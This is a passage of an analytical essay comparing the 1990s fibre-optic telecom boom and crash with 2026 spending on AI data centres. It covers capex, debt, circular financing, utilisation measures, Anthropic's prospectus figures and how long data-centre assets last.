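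TaoSecurity quotes Odlyzko's estimates, published in The Economist, that in the four years from the beginning of 1998 the amount of fibre in the ground grew fivefold and the capacity of each strand 100-fold, so total capacity grew 500-fold. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 50 times as much as capacity, causing a severe shortage. With yearly doubling, traffic would have grown 16-fold, and the increase in capacity per strand would have been six times that, even without any new fibre.

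Odlyzko put the actual growth in demand lower still, at a factor of four. His figure probably includes telephone calls, whose volume was growing by only about 8 per cent a year. By his and Coffman's figures, calls made up over 80 per cent of long-distance traffic at the end of 1997. Over the next three years internet traffic grew about eightfold, but total long-distance traffic only about doubled.

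The 500-fold increase was in potential capacity. To use it, carriers had to buy expensive lasers and electronics, but they could add these one channel at a time, so they didn't have to pay for equipment long before they needed it. Because every rival on a route could also add channels this way, they could all meet new orders quickly, and no carrier could charge much for having spare capacity.

According to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, investors had overlooked how fast the technology would improve. It cites a 2001 paper in Nature that put the theoretical limit of a single fibre at about 100 terabits a second, 50 times what systems then achieved. But the crash had begun in 2000, and WDM equipment was already being sold. *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) reports that Ciena, one of the companies that made it, had sales of $1.6 billion at its peak.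 Investors could have learned from the equipment makers' sales figures that existing fibre was gaining capacity.

### Debt, loans from suppliers and capacity swaps

Debt paid for most telecommunications investment in these years, according to The Irish Times' *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called*. Level 3's co-founder Kevin O'Hara recalls that the company was spending about $110 million a week on its network, or $5.7 billion a year. A network earns nothing until it is finished and has customers, but interest is due from the start. Builders therefore needed fast revenue growth or new loans to pay for the old ones. New loans became more expensive as the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from about 4.7 per cent in early 1999 to 6.5 per cent in May 2000.

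Some of the loans came from equipment makers. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, which Winstar used largely to buy from Lucent. The arrangement let Lucent report sales to a customer that could not have paid in cash, but if the customer failed, Lucent would lose both the loan and future orders. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent declined to lend it more.

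Carriers could also create revenue by swapping capacity. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million worth of capacity for 20 years. The payments cancel out, but each carrier records $100 million of revenue at once and spreads the cost of what it bought over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Ignoring the cost of the capacity it sold, each appears to have made $95 million in the first year. Global Crossing and Qwest made such swaps with each other in 2001, and Qwest later removed the revenue from its accounts.

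Spreading the cost over so many years was questionable even without any intent to deceive. Odlyzko pointed out that owners of undersea cables still sold capacity on 25-year contracts, although a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years. He thought buyers should write off the cost over about three years, which would raise the yearly cost in the example from $5 million to $33 million.

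The loans and swaps also hid how weak demand was. An investor who saw Lucent's sales and the carriers' revenue rising could reasonably take both as confirmation of the traffic forecast, but Lucent's own loans had funded some of those sales, and some of the revenue came from carriers swapping capacity with each other.

### Falling prices and bankruptcies

Coffman and Odlyzko date the crash to 2000, when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded the traffic. Prices were already falling. The research firm TeleGeography found that the price of capacity between major cities in the United States and Europe fell by about 70 per cent a year for three years in a row (Mark, 2002, *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*). A 155-megabit-per-second line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002.

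Prices could fall this far because a finished network costs little more to run full than empty. A carrier in debt would sell spare capacity for anything above that small extra cost. TeleGeography's Stephan Beckert said in 2002 that carriers were basing prices on short-term costs and "the fear of bankruptcy court".

Capacity also stayed on the market when its owners went bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating its network while a court reduces its debts, and it emerges with less interest to pay than its rivals. Dreazen warned that such companies might cut prices further and bankrupt others.

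After three years of prices falling by 70 per cent a year, a carrier whose traffic doubled every year would be selling eight times as much but earning 78 per cent less.

Winstar and 360networks went bankrupt in 2001, and Global Crossing followed in January 2002. Global Crossing's main business was selling capacity on its own cables, so the fall in prices hit it directly. WorldCom filed in July 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy ever. It is a less straightforward example because it also had a large telephone business and had falsified its accounts. Falling prices gave WorldCom a reason to hide its results, but it was responsible for the fraud. It recorded fees paid to other carriers, an ordinary running cost, as capital expenditure, which inflated its reported profits. Dreazen put the irregularities known at the time at more than $7.4 billion.

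Banyan Hill counts 23 telecommunications companies that had gone bankrupt by 2002. Level 3 survived, though its shares lost more than 95 per cent of their value. A group led by the investor Warren Buffett put in $500 million, which Level 3 used to start buying weaker rivals.

The manufacturers suffered even though traffic never stopped growing, because their sales depended on how fast the carriers added capacity. Suppose a carrier with 100 units of equipment expects traffic to double, and orders another 100. The next year it has 200 units and expects to need only 10 per cent more, so it orders 20. The carrier's network is still growing, but the manufacturer's sales have fallen by 80 per cent. A carrier that has overbuilt may order nothing.

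The share price of Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002. Ciena's revenue dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million. Lucent and its Canadian competitor Nortel lost orders and had to write off loans to customers. By the autumn of 2002, the shares of both had fallen by about 99 per cent from their peaks. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

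Prices stopped falling in 2002. By October the price of a line between New York and London had risen slightly every month since April, according to Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002). By then many carriers were charging at or below cost.

### How much of the fibre was unused?

Writers who compare AI with the fibre boom often say that only 2.7 per cent of the fibre was in use, or that 85 to 95 per cent of it was dark. Both figures are hard to interpret because a network's capacity can go unused in several ways. A strand may have no equipment attached, it may carry light on only a few of its possible channels, or the channels in use may carry little data.

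Laser Focus World gives estimates for each of these in about 2002, the first two from TeleGeography and the last from the research firm RHK.

| What is counted | Share in use |
|---|---|
| Strands that carry any traffic | 10% |
| Channels in use on those strands | 10% |
| Average traffic as a share of the internet backbone capacity that carriers had equipped | 5–15% |

Multiplying the first two figures shows that carriers were using about 1 per cent of the channels that the fibre in the ground could have carried. If the third figure applies to those channels, average traffic took up about 0.1 per cent of the potential capacity. Someone could therefore describe the same network as 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent used, depending on the measure.

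The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Dreazen, who attributed it to TeleGeography and described it as the share of installed fibre in use nationwide. He seems to have meant strands, because he called much of the rest dark fibre, but that is hard to reconcile with TeleGeography's estimate that 10 per cent of strands carried traffic. The figure may well be a share of potential capacity instead, since TeleGeography also estimated that carriers had lit 1.3 per cent of the potential capacity into Chicago and 1.8 per cent of that in Europe. According to WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002), TeleGeography reported in August 2002 that business internet connections in the largest American markets came to less than 3 per cent of lit long-distance capacity, which is a different measure.

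Later writers have altered the claim further. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* applies the 2.7 per cent figure only to fibre laid in the preceding few years, a restriction Dreazen did not make.

Smith writes in Fortune that 85 to 95 per cent of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash, but names no source. Fortune notes that it used generative AI for an initial draft of the article. The range is compatible with TeleGeography's estimate that 90 per cent of strands were dark. It also equals 100 minus RHK's 5 to 15 per cent, which measured traffic on equipment already in place. If the range came from RHK's figure, it does not measure dark fibre. Dreazen thought much of the dark fibre might never be used, but streaming video absorbed a good deal of it in the 2010s.

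The length of the fibre causes similar confusion. Smith and The Irish Times both write of more than 80 million miles of cable, but they must mean strands, because that much cable would reach most of the way to the Sun. KMI Research, which counted strands, put the American total at 170 million km (106 million miles) at the end of 2001, with only 23 per cent of it in long-distance networks.

Some people in the industry denied that there was a glut. The consultancy TeleChoice studied 22 routes between the 12 largest American cities and concluded that the glut was largely a myth, according to eWeek's *study fiber glut running out fast*. It described 63 per cent of the routes, or 14 of them, as "at or near capacity", apparently because their networks were running at 70 per cent of capacity. TeleChoice presumably meant the capacity of the equipment already installed, because no other reading fits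 the other estimates. A route can be 70 per cent full in that sense while most of its strands are dark and the carriers can add channels without digging.

The TIA argued more convincingly that networks need spare capacity for peaks in traffic and for rerouting when a line breaks. It estimated that some need 32 to 50 times their average demand, so low utilisation alone does not prove waste. But RHK put North America's average internet traffic at about 500 gigabits a second. Even 50 times that is only 25 terabits a second, while the potential capacity into Chicago alone was 1,800 terabits a second. Three years of 70 per cent price falls are also hard to explain unless carriers had far more to sell than customers wanted.

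### How much money did the boom cost?

The totals in circulation range from $100 billion to $2 trillion, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | Spending on American fibre networks, 1998–2000 | IEEE ComSoc |
| $200 billion | Odlyzko's estimate of spending on unnecessary networks worldwide, $150 billion of it in the United States | TaoSecurity |
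| $444 billion | All capital expenditure by US telecommunications companies, 1996–2001 | The Irish Times |
| About $500 billion | Telecommunications investment during the boom | The Irish Times |
| About $1 trillion | Debt of the industry by 2002 | Banyan Hill |
| About $1 trillion | Money lost, as estimated in The Economist | TaoSecurity |
| About $2 trillion | Fall in the market value of telecommunications companies by 2002 | Banyan Hill |

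The $500 billion is probably the $444 billion rounded up, since both appear in the same column. Both figures cover capital expenditure by all telecommunications companies, which includes mobile networks, telephone exchanges and local lines as well as fibre. IEEE ComSoc estimates that companies spent about 1 per cent of US GDP on fibre over half a decade. This more plausibly means 1 per cent of one year's GDP in total, or roughly $100 billion, than 1 per cent in each of five years. The latter would be nearly $500 billion, more than the whole industry's capital expenditure in a comparable period.

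The $2 trillion is lost share value, not investment. When a share falls from $100 to $1, its owners are $99 poorer on paper, but the company never spent that money on cable. Much of the value existed only because investors had believed the traffic forecast. Adding the debt to the investment would count the same dollars twice, because companies borrowed in order to invest.

Only Odlyzko tries to separate wasted spending from the rest. If his figure of $150 billion is right for the United States and covers roughly the same years as the industry's $444 billion of capital expenditure, about a third of that expenditure went into networks that nobody needed at the time.

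## Whether AI data centres repeat the fibre boom

Fibre carriers believed an exaggerated traffic forecast, laid far more fibre than they used and borrowed heavily to do it, while WDM multiplied the capacity of each strand. Whether AI data centres end in a similar glut depends on how far these four causes recur.

Companies are investing more in AI data centres than they did in the fibre boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are the main *hyperscalers*, companies that run data centres on a very large scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much they expect to invest in 2026.

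| Capex expected for 2026 ($ billion) | In January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

All American telecommunications companies together invested $444 billion from 1996 to 2001, though prices have nearly doubled since then. Not all of the new money pays for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. The companies' early guidance for 2027 points to further increases, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

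### Revenue and use

During the fibre boom, outsiders had to estimate internet traffic because the carriers did not publish it. For AI, some accounts are now public. Anthropic published its stock-market prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of the same period in 2025. Businesses that use its Claude models for programming and office tasks account for much of the growth. Within a year, the number of customers spending $100,000 or more annually rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000.

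Revenue that grows 14-fold in a year doubles about every 96 days. UUNet claimed almost the same rate for internet traffic, and the carriers went wrong by expecting a short spurt to last. Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Its revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times as much as in the first. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, a figure from Bloomberg, not the prospectus. That is 45 per cent more than in the second quarter, or a doubling about every 170 days.

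One company's revenue is an uncertain guide to the whole market. Anthropic may have lost customers to OpenAI in the third quarter, as thezvi believes. If so, total demand grew faster than Anthropic's sales. OpenAI has filed for a listing confidentially, so no comparable accounts are public. Figures for its revenue come from its own statements and from press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources.

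The companies that rent out computing power are also selling much more of it. Google Cloud's revenue was 82 per cent higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In the third quarter it was 103 per cent higher, at $30.7 billion, while AWS grew 39 per cent to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Anthropic rents computing power from both, so adding its revenue to theirs would count some customers' payments twice. But Anthropic's whole computing bill averaged $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year, far too little to account for the two companies' $77 billion of cloud sales in the third quarter.

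Google reports use as well as revenue. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for requests from other software, more than four times the rate a year earlier. Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, because a model that reasons for longer uses more of them to answer the same question.

Growing sales do not yet mean that the investment pays. Alphabet spends about 65 per cent of its infrastructure budget on servers and network equipment, whose cost it spreads over six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the same split applied to all four hyperscalers and the buildings lasted 20 years, capex of $730 billion would add

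730 × (0.65/6 + 0.35/20) ≈ $92 billion

to their yearly costs, before electricity, staff or any return for investors. After six years of spending at that rate, the yearly cost would be about $550 billion.

By this method, the 2026 capex of Amazon and Alphabet alone adds about $53 billion to annual costs. Annualised third-quarter sales at their cloud divisions were $114 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase also has to cover running costs, and some of it comes from Google's sales of its own chips. Still, the fibre carriers needed this kind of revenue growth and did not get it.

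### Idle chips

People who reject the comparison with fibre often say that no AI chips stand idle, and several companies' statements support them. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has. Google says the same of its data centres, and Alphabet is renting capacity from other cloud companies, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

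These claims come from companies that want to justify their spending, and none of them is a measurement of utilisation. Martin Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, also describes utilisation as very high, based partly on an unnamed contact at a hyperscaler who told him that free users get many errors at peak times. But a data centre that is full at peak times can still be half empty at night, so these errors don't establish that average utilisation is high.

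As with fibre, capacity can go unused in several ways. A chip may sit in a warehouse for lack of a building with enough electricity, it may be installed but have no customer, or a customer may have rented it and left it unused. Even a busy chip usually performs well under half the calculations it theoretically could, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Whether a claim of "no idle chips" is true can therefore depend on which measure is used.

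High utilisation is weaker evidence of paying demand in AI than it would have been in telecommunications. An AI developer can always use spare chips for another experiment, even if customers don't want them, whereas a carrier had no such use for spare fibre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use for at least 66 per cent. A developer that had to save money could therefore free a large share of its chips by cutting back research.

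### Capacity ordered for later years

Today's shortage reflects decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and Alderson estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build. The companies have already ordered a great deal for delivery after 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that, at the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, some lasting beyond 2031.

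Suppose a company can handle 80 units of work while its customers want 100. It expects demand to double every year, so it orders enough capacity to handle 400 units in two years' time. If demand grows by 50 per cent a year instead, customers will want 225 units and 44 per cent of the capacity will be idle. The initial shortage is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to judge which forecast is right. Several competitors may also be building for the same customers, as the carriers did between large American cities.

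Anthropic's ability to meet its own commitments depends heavily on growth. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times count of as much as $807 billion in commitments for computing power, chips and data centres over the next decade, though some of the agreements are conditional. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest agreements would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. To keep that proportion with a bill of $103 billion, it would need revenue of $187 billion a year, 2.8 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

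If revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, it would get there in less than nine months. At 10 per cent a quarter, it would take nearly three years. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the suppliers will expect payment either way, whereas Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

### Better chips and software

The number of chips that AI requires is

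amount of use × computation per unit of use / computation per chip.

Suppose use rises tenfold, software halves the computation each task needs, and new chips do five times as much work. The number of chips needed is then 10 × ½ / 5 = 1 times the original number, so it hasn't changed. A company that had built for ten times as many chips would have repeated the carriers' mistake, even if it had forecast use perfectly.

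Better software is a closer counterpart to WDM than better chips are. It runs on chips already in place, just as carriers could attach WDM equipment to fibre already in the ground. A better chip helps only an owner who buys it. In the example, the owner would have to replace every old chip. With the software improvement alone, the owner would need five times as many old chips.

Alderson bases his argument on chips. He estimates that the capacity of a fibre rose 100,000-fold in about a decade, while the work an AI chip does for each unit of electricity has risen by only about 40 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate a fivefold gain takes almost five years, so new chips will not suddenly make the old ones unnecessary. He also notes that a leading Nvidia chip drew 300 watts in 2017 and 1,000 to 1,200 in 2024. This point is weak because a chip that draws four times as much power may do far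 more than four times the work.

He names faster gains in efficiency as the biggest risk to his argument and says he has seen no sign of them, but there were signs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better models and software cut the price of achieving a given benchmark score to about a third each year. If chips also improved by 40 per cent a year, a data centre with a fixed power supply could handle 4.2 times as much use each year as the year before, provided the owner kept replacing the chips. Google's token count grew at about the same rate.

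Google is nevertheless short of capacity. One likely reason is that the threefold gain applies to a fixed level of performance, while customers keep moving to more capable models, which often need more computation. Training also uses chips. If customers decided that existing models were good enough, much more of the gain would become spare capacity. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, use of Muse will have to grow more than tenfold to justify the same spending.

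### DeepSeek and the rebound in use

People may use AI more as it becomes cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worthwhile for more purposes. More efficient AI could likewise increase total computation, but only if the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the computation for each task falls. If each task needs a fifth as much computation, the total rises by 60 per cent when people give AI eight times as many tasks, but falls by 40 per cent when they give it only three times as many.

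In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at the time. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. Many investors inferred that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion.

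The hyperscalers then bought more chips. Their capex was about $250 billion in 2024, by Fitzgerald's figures, and they plan nearly three times that for 2026. Investors who expected spending to fall were wrong for at least two years. But this doesn't prove that lower costs caused the increase, because models also improved. Capex also reflects expected sales, and the carriers kept building after WDM arrived.

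The fibre boom is a reason not to rely on the Jevons paradox, in which falling prices raise demand enough to increase total spending. Bandwidth prices fell by 70 per cent a year, so traffic had to more than triple each year to keep the carriers' revenue level, but it only doubled. Slow home modems were one reason. The time people need to check an AI model's work, or to reorganise a firm around AI, might limit use in a similar way.

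A better test began in September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. Customers who switch would have to give it two thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue from them to stay the same.

### Profits, bonds and leases

A year ago, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with the money their businesses brought in. The usual measure of this is *free cash flow*, cash from operations minus capex. In the third quarter of 2026 it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. The total for all four over the preceding twelve months was still positive, at $62 billion, but down from $209 billion a year earlier.

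The four companies are filling the gap partly by selling shares. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion this way and Meta $95 billion. Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because shareholders can't force it into bankruptcy when profits disappoint, but it is a less reliable source of money. When its share price falls, a company has to sell more of itself to raise the same sum, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their results.

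Debt fills the rest of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That equals roughly 40 per cent of their capex. *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes a higher figure from CNBC of $680 billion of AI-related debt by October, which presumably covers other borrowers too.

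Bonds at least appear in a company's accounts. Many data centres belong instead to a separate company that borrows the money to build them, while a hyperscaler promises to rent the building, buy its output or compensate the lenders if something goes wrong. Meta, for example, will pay 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and promises of this kind at over $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. A company with a long lease has to keep paying if demand disappoints, much as it would with a loan.

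The hyperscalers can bear more of this than the fibre carriers could. Alphabet's operations brought in $42 billion in the third quarter, even after it paid a $5.2 billion fine, and it holds $265 billion in cash and securities. If it stopped building, most of its shortfall would disappear, though it would still have to pay for what it has already ordered.

*Neoclouds*, which mainly rent out AI chips, have no such income to fall back on. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has $87 billion in liabilities and $4 billion in equity, according to Thoelcke. If its assets were worth 5 per cent less than it paid for them, the loss would exceed its equity. The software company Oracle has an established business, but it too is borrowing to build data centres. It had $118 billion of long-term debt at the end of August, and its quarterly interest bill had risen by 55 per cent to $1.4 billion.

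These borrowers would also suffer most from a price war. A chip that draws 1,200 watts around the clock uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $1,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. Like a carrier with a finished cable, a struggling neocloud could therefore cut its prices steeply and still more than cover its electricity bill.

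Interest rates have risen too, as they did before the telecommunications crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, reports that government bond yields in several advanced economies are near their highest for almost two decades. Refinancing is becoming more expensive while much of the capacity is still under construction.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

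The Bank of England describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It uses *circular* to mean that companies fund their own customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which buys computing power from Microsoft. Chip makers also fund their customers. Nvidia is a major investor in a company that rents Nvidia's chips to Anthropic, and Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's $95 billion share issue.

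In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Chi Onwurah recognises this from the late 1990s, when she was an engineer at a company that made equipment for internet carriers. The company often gave customers the money to buy its products. Everyone got paid back as long as the boom continued, but then the company went bankrupt.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker records $10 billion in sales, but no money has come in from outside the two companies. Whether this is harmful depends on how much the developer then earns from its own customers by using the chips. If it earns $15 billion, it can pay for the next order itself and the investment was a good one. If it earns $1 billion, the next order depends on another investment.

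By this standard, Anthropic is in much better shape than Winstar was when it bought equipment with Lucent's loans. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost twice its computing costs, and thezvi reports that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. That sum would cover only about 15 months of the five largest agreements, so its position could worsen when the larger orders arrive. Anthropic's accounts also do not show whether OpenAI or smaller companies could pay their suppliers without new investment.

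Circular deals also spread losses. When one AI company falls in value, the suppliers that own shares in it lose money, and they may lose its orders too. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, partly on its stake in SpaceX, which builds AI data centres.

### The case for repetition and the case against

Onwurah, who now chairs the science and technology committee of the British House of Commons, expects the boom to end when lenders refuse to keep funding it. She points out that the companies supplying infrastructure in the late 1990s also went under, though investors had thought them safe, like those who sold shovels in the gold rush.

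She cites an estimate that AI infrastructure will need more than $2.5 trillion in revenue a year by 2030, and argues that AI is in trouble whether or not it earns that much. If it does, the money will come mostly from firms that have cut jobs, and the loss of trillions of dollars in salaries would cause social upheaval and, because private debt is already high, perhaps a financial crash. If it does not, AI companies will be unable to repay their loans and the crash will come first. She expects that crash to be worse than the one in 2001, because there is more debt and technology, media and telecommunications companies now make up nearly half of the American large-cap stock market.

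Her account of the financing is well supported, but the dilemma is less convincing. She does not say how the $2.5 trillion was calculated. Six years of capex at the present rate would cost the hyperscalers $550 billion a year, less than a quarter of that figure, so it presumably assumes much higher investment or includes other companies, running costs and profits. AI revenue also does not all have to come out of salaries, since firms pay for software that lets the same staff produce more, and Google earns money from AI through advertising.

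Alderson expects companies to overbuild too, but thinks they have good reason to. Someone planning a data centre three years ahead can't know whether it will need three times today's capacity or 50 times. That depends mainly on *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A long conversation with a chatbot uses 3,000 to 4,000 tokens, while a session with a coding agent can use over 150,000. Building too much wastes some money, but a company that builds too little may lose its customers for good.

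He thinks AI would recover from such a mistake. If companies prepared for 50-fold growth and got 30-fold, their data centres would be 60 per cent full and would fill up later. He accepts that there could be two or three years of financial trouble, including write-downs and mergers, but considers this different from building fibre that nobody would use.

That difference is smaller than he suggests. Streaming video eventually used much of the dark fibre, but too late to help the carriers' lenders and shareholders. A data centre that fills up three years late can also bankrupt its owner if the loan falls due first. Unused chips also lose value much faster than unused cables.

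Part of his argument is also out of date. His figures end in 2025, when Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were, in his words, "extremely cash flow positive". In their latest quarters, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. His argument about demand is stronger. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the fibre boom never matched.

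Several developments would help to decide between them.

| What to watch | Would favour Onwurah | Would favour Alderson |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a given type of chip | Falls much faster than newer chips improve | Falls about as fast as newer chips improve |
| Customers' total spending after a price cut | Falls | Rises |
| AI developers' revenue | Grows more slowly than the capacity they have ordered | Keeps pace with that capacity |
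| Reasons for late or cancelled deliveries | Too few customers | Too little power or too few chips |
| New borrowing | Pays the interest on earlier loans | Shrinks as revenue catches up with capex |
| Orders from companies that suppliers have funded | Stop without new investment | Continue out of the companies' own revenue |

As of the end of 2026, the evidence mostly supports Alderson on demand but increasingly supports Onwurah on borrowing. Both could be right, about different companies. A modest shortfall in revenue could bankrupt neoclouds like CoreWeave, much as it did Winstar and Global Crossing, while leaving Alphabet or Microsoft with no more than a few years of poor profits.

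## What a crash would leave behind and do to AI progress

People who expect AI investors to lose money often find some comfort in the fibre boom, because the networks outlived the companies that built them and served later firms cheaply. Andrew Oram makes this argument in the Linux Professional Institute's *We Will Need All Those Data Centers (Part 1)*. He also cites American railways in the late nineteenth century, which went on to supply fast-growing cities with food even though nearly a fifth of the mileage went into receivership. He expects data centres to find users eventually too.

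That depends on how long the assets last. Even if they last long enough, AI may improve more slowly without new investment.

### Who used the dark fibre

Companies bought fibre cheaply after the crash, but it is hard to establish how cheaply. During the bust, Knowledge at Wharton quoted a prediction that somebody would soon own telephone and internet networks "for pennies on the investment dollar". TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* reports that creditors often sold networks for a fraction of what they had cost. The Wharton quotation is only a forecast, and "a fraction" could mean a half or a twentieth.

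The best-documented buyer is Level 3, which absorbed the networks of failed competitors. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) reported that Level 3 bought ICG's fibre in April 2006 and that owners were lighting more and more dark fibre. The glut was therefore shrinking about six years after the crash began. CenturyLink paid $34 billion for Level 3 in 2017. TechFinitive attributes that price to the cheap acquisitions, but Level 3 had also spent billions on its own network, so the price does not show what the dark fibre was worth.

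Google often appears in this story too. eWeek's *Google and Its Continuing Dark Fiber Mystery* quotes a claim that Google bought dark fibre to get ahead of other American companies in adopting a new system of internet addresses. The claim was speculation about Google's plans and is weak evidence that it bought any fibre. Onwurah says Google, Microsoft, Amazon and later Facebook were winners of the crash because they had the money to buy would-be rivals. The next generation of firms may have got cheap capacity, but it also had less competition.

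Universities were among the users, and Communications of the ACM reports that a growing share of them had dark-fibre links to their internet providers between 2005 and 2011. It adds that companies still had to lay new fibre, because the boom had concentrated on places like New York and San Francisco and most buildings had none. Some of the old fibre may never have been used. *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, raises the question of how much of it is still dark, broken or inaccessible.

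### What would outlast an AI crash

The owner of a strand of fibre laid in 1999 could make it carry far more traffic in 2015 than when it was new just by replacing the equipment at its ends. In an AI data centre, however, the servers are both the most expensive part and the fastest to age.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives lifetimes for the equipment at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer.

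| Equipment | Assumed lifetime |
|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 6 years of intensive use, then 4 of lighter use |
| Storage | 9 years |
| Cooling | 20 years |
| Electrical supply | 25 years |

Jean Zay serves researchers, so it has less reason than a commercial data centre to replace chips that still work. The long lifetimes in the last two rows are closer to commercial practice. Microsoft now assumes that some of its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15, according to Digital Citizen's *Nvidia A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise*.

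The closest counterpart to dark fibre is therefore a building with cooling and a grid connection, where a new owner can install new chips. Power plants built for AI would also remain useful. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds might buy such assets cheaply and use them to power the next phase of growth.

An asset's lifetime also determines how much it must earn each year. If investors want a yearly return of *r* and the asset lasts *n* years, each dollar invested has to earn

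r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

a year, after running costs. The table uses a return of 10 per cent. Its last column assumes that the asset stands idle for three years and has to earn everything in the years it has left.

| Lifetime | Needed per dollar each year | Needed after three idle years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 32 cents | 146 cents |
| 5 years | 26 cents | 77 cents |
| 6 years | 23 cents | 54 cents |
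| 20 years | 12 cents | 17 cents |

Alderson expects that data centres built too early will fill up a few years later. An asset that lasts 20 years but sits unused for the first three must then earn about two fifths more each year to give the same return, while one that lasts five years must earn nearly three times as much.

A low purchase price makes up for only part of this. Suppose someone buys each asset after three years for 10 cents on the dollar. For every dollar of the original cost, fibre with 17 years left has to earn just over 1 cent a year, while chips with two years left have to earn almost 6 cents.

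By the same formula, the hyperscalers' capex for 2026, which adds $92 billion to their yearly costs, would have to bring in about $139 billion a year to earn a 10 per cent return.

### How long do AI chips last?

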